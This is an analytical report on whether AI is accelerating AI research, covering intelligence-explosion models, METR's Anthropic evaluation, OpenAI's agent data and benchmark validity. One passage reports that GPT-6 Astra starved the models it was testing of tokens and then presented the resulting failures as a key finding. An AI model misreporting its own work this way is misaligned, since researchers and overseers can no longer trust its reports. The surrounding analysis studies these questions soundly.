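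On average, the estimates give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At those values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months (a recent estimate for gains in training efficiency), progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The value of λ looks too high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but the economic model behind the equation caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. Lowering λ wouldn't necessarily bring r below 1, because past growth mostly determines the ratio of λ to β, so the estimate of β would fall too. But it would slow the explosion. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17.

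A more serious problem is that the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from greater computing power. Compute grew rapidly in the same years, and some inventions, including the Transformer, help far more at large scale than at small scale. If growth in compute produced 40% of the efficiency gains in the invented field above, its r would fall from 1.5 to 0.9. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which is an error in the other direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people named on papers, which could bias the result either way. The data make an r above 1 plausible but fall far short of establishing it.

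Full automation would also cause an initial jump in the pace of software progress, whatever the value of r, because a company would suddenly have far more researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, where Davidson works, puts the new pace at 2 to 32 times that of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If r is below 1, this gain would then fade. In a toy model by Davidson, an r high enough for a software explosion leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human experts, in around a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that model as one input to its forecasts.

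### The part that people still do

AI companies already use models for much of their programming, so doubts about automation centre on judgement, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. METR's evaluation-design task gives these doubts some support, because models produced nothing on it that METR's researchers considered useful. Ord has made a similar point about mathematics, where AI proves theorems but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

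Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a machine that works through a long list of conjectures gives them only part of what they want. An AI company mostly wants a training method that works, and it can find out by experiment. Patel also relays the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. This example is less persuasive than the general point, because it is easy to see which ideas to combine once somebody has combined them, and in 2015 many other combinations presumably looked just as good.

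A small amount of work that AI can't do may still hold back everything else. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated for parallel computing, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 90% of a research project 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than 10 times as fast, because people would still need a tenth of the original time to do their part.

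The same law makes late progress in automation very valuable. The maximum speedup is 2x when AI can do half the work, 10x at 90% and 100x at 99%. A company that moves from 90% to 99% raises its maximum speedup tenfold, as much as it did in going from zero to 90%. If better models keep taking over the remaining work, research could speed up sharply near the end, after years of modest gains.

The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but Todd notes that researchers could switch to projects that can use huge amounts of basic engineering. In a 2026 model by Davidson and three colleagues, as Chan and colleagues describe it, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, or how much they will matter.

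If AI became as good as expert researchers, there could be millions of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, and it would leave OpenAI no capacity for customers.

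### Whether labor can replace compute

Twenty million researchers would still have to share the company's chips for their experiments. Most AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labor would not bring enormous speed-ups.

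Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this into a question about substitution. They model research output, F, as a function of research compute, K, and labor, L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects the importance of compute, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace it. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. With equal weights and fixed compute, extra labor multiplies research output as follows.

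| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

Below 1, research output has a ceiling. In the bottom row, the company can at most double its output, however many AI researchers it runs.

According to Chan and colleagues, whether software alone could cause an explosion in AI progress depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If a new method has to be tested at 1% of the final model's scale, for example, tests need more compute as models grow, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't help, because they make the tests and the final training run more efficient by the same factor. If much smaller tests are good enough, compute is a far weaker constraint.

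Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the concern that automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might have discarded the Transformer and mixture of experts (a design in which only part of a model works on each token), because both help only at large scale. However, developers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI researchers could look for better ways to do this. Some algorithmic improvements also need no experiments.

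Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has so far seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop a further speed-up. This is useful evidence about a period when the industry's compute was still growing quickly. But the argument for a software explosion is about what happens when labor grows much faster than compute, which no company has tried yet.

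### Data and time

Developers may also run short of data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In maths and programming, models increasingly learn instead from their own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked. AI research has much the same advantage, because an agent can change a training method and measure whether it helps. Biology mostly lacks this advantage, so AI could improve itself rapidly while slow laboratory experiments held back its progress in biology.

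Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some of the largest runs. In the simple growth equation, improvements feed back instantly, but in practice each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Ord shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't reach infinity by a particular date, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

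AI progress can accelerate dramatically without diverging. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. This is faster than exponential growth, but Ord points out that the pattern can continue forever without the measure becoming infinite.

Developers can shorten some loops by improving a model after pretraining instead of pretraining a new one, but Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly. An agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but the gains will be limited while the underlying model stays the same. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the work and the generation time fell, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. On a logarithmic scale, this would appear as two straight lines joined by a bend, followed by a plateau.

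With so little direct evidence about these limits, well-informed people can reach quite different conclusions. In a November debate, Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

### How much labor a doubled pace requires

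The equations can also be used in reverse, to infer from a measured speed-up how much help researchers must be getting. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and supposes that AI is responsible.

On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress must more than double its pace to double the total growth rate. If algorithms normally supply a share a of the growth, their progress must be 1 + 1/a times as fast, which is 3 times if they supply half and 2.25 times if they supply 80%. Cotra settles on a range of about 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

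Labor is only one input to algorithmic progress. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights for labor and experiment compute, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labor if compute is fixed. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. Staff numbers can't suddenly grow faster, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace. After several months of that, Cotra guesses that AI now helps Anthropic as much as giving each researcher around ten days for every actual day. This is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because people working at the same time duplicate effort and have to coordinate.

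In spring 2026 Todd used similar reasoning to argue that AI was not yet speeding up progress much. Todd took researchers to be about 1.6 times as productive as before, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the same 1.6 figure for engineering alone, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to algorithms, and estimates that overall progress is 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The square-root rule gives a very similar result.

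| Labor multiplied by | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace, if algorithms supply 60% | Overall pace, if algorithms supply 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Todd and Cotra therefore agree roughly on how labor turns into progress. Their examples differ in how much help researchers get, and if both are right, that help grew about sixfold between spring and November. Lifland and colleagues say AI has sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold rather than twofold, which by the same rule still requires 3.5 to 4.7 times as much labor.

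The amount of labor needed depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. To triple the speed of algorithmic progress, a company needs 39 times the labor if labor has a weight of 0.3, 9 times if the weight is 0.5, and about 5 times if it is 0.7. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, no amount of labor is enough. So if AI really did double overall progress, that would be evidence against a compute bottleneck that severe, unless the company had also greatly increased its compute for experiments.

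### Revenue and chips

Progress can also compound through money. Better models earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces better models. Todd calls this a flywheel. It is probably one reason training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so it is already part of the trend. It would make progress accelerate only if it made compute grow faster than that.

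The limited supply of chips makes this difficult. The price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd noted that it had risen by 30% in four months. A company that triples its budget in a year can buy 4.3 times as much compute if prices fall by 30%, but only 2.3 times as much if they rise by 30%. High prices encourage companies to build more factories and data centres, but these take years to finish.

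AI could speed up the production of chips more directly. It already helps design them, and robots might eventually automate much of their manufacture. Ord describes a simple model of this loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

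Real chipmaking has a long generation time. Ord says it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips. Even if the minimum generation time were only a year, speeds in Solomonoff's model would settle into doubling once a year. That is twice the original rate of doubling, but the rate would stop rising. Chips from new factories would also ease the shortage of compute for experiments, which could restart a software explosion that had stalled for lack of it.

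## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Whether AI progress already compounds depends on how much AI helps AI researchers. In the first careful experiment on this question, AI slowed programmers down.

### A trial that became hard to repeat

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they already planned to do. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

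The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and their knowledge of their own code gave them a large advantage over those models. Their misjudgment of AI's effect is still relevant. They thought AI had cut their time to 80% of normal when it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Its *February 2026 progress report* states that developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

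These figures probably understate the benefit. The trial needs developers who will do some of their tasks without AI, and they had become scarce. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for ten tasks and makes no difference to ten others of the same length, the true saving is 25%. If developers hold back eight of the ten tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving is only 8%. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

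METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but the trial could no longer show by how much, because it gets harder to find a control group as AI tools improve.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, rather than timing people with and without AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither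 requested nor received access to the models themselves.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table gives the AECI's pace since October 2025 as a multiple of its pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
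| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported simply that development was moving "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but Brinsa points out that METR's team was not unanimous.

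The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This assumption matters more as Anthropic's benchmarks saturate. If a model's score rises from 95% to 98%, its odds of success rise from 19:1 to 49:1. But if one question in every hundred has a wrong answer key, the model's score on the other 99 rises from about 96% to 99%, and its odds from about 24:1 to 98:1. Excluding the faulty question makes the improvement about 50% larger on a logarithmic scale.

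METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. dprkay reads the current trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Epoch AI's public record rose at about 15 points a year between December 2025 and September 2026. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's internal progress has been about twice as fast as the industry's public progress over roughly the same period. Part of that gap could come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

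Mowshowitz accepts that results from the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. The newer, unreleased internal models also stay above the old trend, which makes a lasting change more plausible. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

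METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so its help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica stresses that the estimate is tentative and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR does not give separate figures for different stages of model training.

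One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

So far, AI mostly helps people do AI research. METR found that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". A separate measure, the share of a company's research that AI performs, is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track this share. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up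 from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

That measure weights tasks by human working time, so Amdahl's law applies. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no other help, Anthropic's research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from help with the other 74%, which people still lead. (Claude also supplies some of the ratings behind the 26% figure, which is a reason to be careful with it.)

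### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details could help competitors speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore lack much of what they would need to check the 80% figure or METR's view that no bottleneck will soon stop a further speed-up.

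METR acknowledges that this leaves the public relying on its judgement more than is ideal. It says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR's independence was also under some strain. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

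METR's record is a reason to give its judgement some weight. It had published the 2025 trial in which AI slowed developers down, and it had repeatedly criticised companies for relying on their staff's beliefs about their own productivity. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR's record can't replace the missing data, and readers who distrust its judgement have little evidence beyond the AECI.

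### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

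Anthropic's earlier evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research was weak. Its February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used Claude. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey results provided little information about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before it was fully automated.

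In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

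METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of 2. The estimates are so uncertain that small choices in the analysis can put a model on either side of that threshold, so the disagreement is more about how to describe Anthropic's pace than about how fast it was moving.

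In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, read METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough. The statement is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it is not a second measurement of the current pace.

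### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents than about how much faster its models improve as a result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* post (2026) on November 18.

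| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Success on delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on delegated tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than the people in its research organization worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor there. In October, they averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

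The 3.1 figure measures days of running time, although Fortune (2026) described it as days of "research output". An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better way to train models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also distinguishes running time from output, and says that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output.

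In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI notes that researchers also had much more compute. If a lack of compute had been limiting them, they would have run more experiments even without help from agents.

The drop in requests for help can be tied more specifically to agents. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one ended them. This suggests that agents have relieved a bottleneck, though OpenAI does not estimate how much it had slowed research.

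The success rates are the closest measure of useful work, and The Rundown AI reports that they count tasks finished without anyone stepping in. But they could also have risen because researchers changed what they delegated. Suppose agents finish 60% of the easier tasks that take people two to four hours and 10% of the harder ones, and never improve. The success rate would still rise from 23% to 46% if the easier tasks went from 26% of the total to 72%. That is a big shift for seven months, so better agents probably account for a good part of the gain. The change in tasks may even have lowered the success rates, since OpenAI says that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks has become more common.

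People still direct most of the work. In the September data, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It therefore warns that overall progress will probably be slower than these measures suggest.

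For the November post, OpenAI also interviewed researchers, who criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents had begun to contribute ideas as well as code by the autumn. Their contribution doesn't explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster around February, when agents ran for less time than people worked. The timing better fits OpenAI catching up after two slow years of pretraining.

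The November post counts lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the ECI as outputs. Only the index measures how good the resulting models are. METR found no break in the public ECI in 2026, so the much heavier use of agents at OpenAI has not yet produced a second acceleration visible in that index. METR (2026) explained in a July note why such evidence arrives late. Faster research affects a capability trend only once a model that benefited from it is finished, and isolating AI's share then requires estimating how much human researchers and extra compute contributed.

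### Staff estimates and outside estimates

In late 2025 Anthropic reported that its power users' median estimate of their own productivity was about twice the normal level. By October 2026 staff estimated, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The later figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

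Most other estimates are far lower, partly because they measure something else.

| Estimate | People's own work | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's power users, late 2025 | 2 times | – |
| Todd, spring 2026 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt, for 2026 | – | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September 2026 | – | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | – |
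| METR, October 2026 | – | About 2 times, not all due to AI |

Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only a small speed-up this year. Greenblatt's range and METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October can't both be right, though METR's lower figures come close to the top of Greenblatt's range.

The 12-fold and 2-fold figures conflict much less than they seem to. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, researchers who work 12 times as fast make algorithmic progress only about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12). If algorithms supply 60–80% of overall progress, overall progress becomes 2.5 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra allows for that and estimates a needed uplift of around 10, which she notes is surprisingly close to what staff report. If staff overestimate their speed by 50%, as the developers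 did in 2025, the 12 becomes 8. But nobody knows whether the error is still that size. People who have used agents all day for months may no longer have a clear idea of how long the work would take by hand, and they may count tasks they would never have attempted without AI.

OpenAI's November survey asked respondents to consider a hypothetical trade rather than estimate a multiple. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative is no agents at all, this implies that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, or 1.7 times as much per person. That is almost exactly Todd's figure and far below 12. The question may explain some of the gap from 12, since losing colleagues also means losing their knowledge, and people may dislike giving them up even hypothetically.

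Kwa takes a different approach, starting from the amount of code that Anthropic produces, though others at METR dispute the assumptions. Faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the job stays slow. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, they could only spend all their time on the other work, which would double the number of projects and the amount of code. If code output more than doubles, then either AI is also helping with the other work or people are writing more code for each project. The second is a serious possibility, because when writing code takes almost no effort, people write a lot of it that adds little to research.

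### Readings that remain open

Public evidence does not rule out that AI has already doubled Anthropic's pace and that the effect is still growing. METR would not be surprised if the pace had tripled. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This possibility has the largest consequences, but most of the direct evidence for it is redacted.

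Anthropic's old pace may also have been unusually slow. If its models had been improving by 21 points a year instead of 15, the current 29 would be an increase of only 1.4 times, and AI might account for little of it. nostalgebraist suggests one possible reason for a slow pace, which is that Anthropic got the gains from reasoning a year after OpenAI. METR also lists a slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

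Mythos complicates both accounts because part of the apparent doubling of the rate may be a one-time gain from that larger model. The internal scores are not yet enough to determine how large that part is.

Finally, the AECI may have risen faster than the abilities people care about. METR's figures apply to well-specified tasks, and agents are best at improving whatever a company can score automatically. A company could therefore get much faster at raising its benchmark scores while making only slightly faster progress on research judgement. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates is 1.1 times, which would mean almost no acceleration even on the benchmarks.

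Comparison with OpenAI is the best available check on all of these. Its researchers now also rely heavily on agents, but its speed-up from reasoning came a year earlier, in 2024. If AI assistance doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI's models should start to improve faster too, mainly in its 2027 releases, given the lag.

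## Benchmark scores compared with real work, revenue and forecasts

The ECI, Anthropic's AECI and METR's time horizons all measure progress on tests. Their implications for the economy depend on their external validity, meaning how well a gain on a test predicts a gain in ordinary work. Test scores can overstate how much work AI can do and still track the pace of progress accurately, as long as the gap between test performance and ordinary work stays the same.

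### Why tests flatter models

Ordinary work is hard to turn into a test because somebody has to supply the background an employee would already know, and an expert may need hours to grade the result. A computer can check a maths answer or run a program in seconds, so most benchmarks consist of clearly specified tasks with checkable answers. Companies use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. Naam calls this a selection bias and finds it even in tests of programming. According to Transformer, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the longer tasks in METR's original study, though those models are now well out of date.

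Leaked answers inflate scores more directly. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's questions but has seen the answers to 20% of them in its training data, so it scores 60%. If the next model is no better but has seen 40% of the answers, it scores 70%, and the 10-point rise looks like an improvement in capability.

Keeping questions secret prevents this, but it doesn't stop developers from training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that public documents describe each of METR's longer tasks, so a developer could generate practice problems like them or pay a data company to write some. The post shows that developers could do this, but it doesn't show how much of the trend such training explains. Benchmarks can also be badly made. When Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the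 other four.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, but a business that wants to leave a task to AI needs it to be right nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each containing an original and three close variants.

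The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, those five would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in total, an estimated 86% of the time.

If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors are concentrated in certain questions. A user who repeats one of those questions will often get another wrong answer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

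These results don't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' scores on a single try, and Kelly and colleagues did not test people on all 16 attempts. The questions were also selected to be hard for models, since each original was included only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong. The exam is better evidence that a 97% score can hide repeated failures than of how often AI fails at simple work.

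### Epoch AI's own jobs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more realistic test, run in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders held them to Epoch AI's standards for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the required points.

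That doesn't mean they had automated 65% of the work. The points they earned may have been the easy ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style, whereas a staff designer's version was simple.

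Employees can still save time by correcting a draft like this, but they have to find every mistake first. Once a model meets the full standard, they can hand the task over to it. This had already happened with basic charts, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right in one try. The value of AI can therefore jump after a modest final improvement, even if capability has been rising steadily.

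In November, Hong reported on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the ECI. This casts doubt on the index's external validity, since an employer comparing the two by ECI score would have seen hardly any difference. But there were so few tasks that a couple of unusual results could account for a good part of the gap.

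Scores on real work can also rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's launch. Some of that increase came from better software around the models. Clients would still have rejected the work on about five projects in six.

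### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google now publish data on their own employees' use of agents, covering far more real work than Epoch AI could grade by hand. Naam converted models' ECI scores into time horizons on METR's scale and compared them with the horizons in the companies' data. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid takeoff, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

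Naam also estimated a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

The ratios above 100 look too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that METR's 80% horizon had reached three hours by April. If it then doubled every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon did, it would have been 6.5 to 8 hours by September. That is 32 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is consistent with Naam's lower ratios.

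Naam's addendum addresses three objections. One is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert. But each year METR's horizon has grown about tenfold and the ECI has risen about 14 points, so each point corresponds to tasks about 18% longer. The index would have to be off by 21 points to create a 33-fold gap, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI in October, and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic's public models were not far ahead then. Its internal models might be, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders can't check.

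The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks nobody could complete, whereas employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. For a model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours and a 50% horizon of 40 hours on possible tasks, adding impossible tasks of every length changes the horizons measured on METR's curve as follows.

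| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| 10% | 3.6 hours | 31 hours |
| 15% | 1.6 hours | 26 hours |
| 19% | 15 minutes | 23 hours |
| 20% | None | 22 hours |

If nearly a fifth of requests were impossible, that alone could explain OpenAI's 12-minute figure, but not its results at 50%. In October the company's agents completed only 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably closer to 3 hours than to 23.

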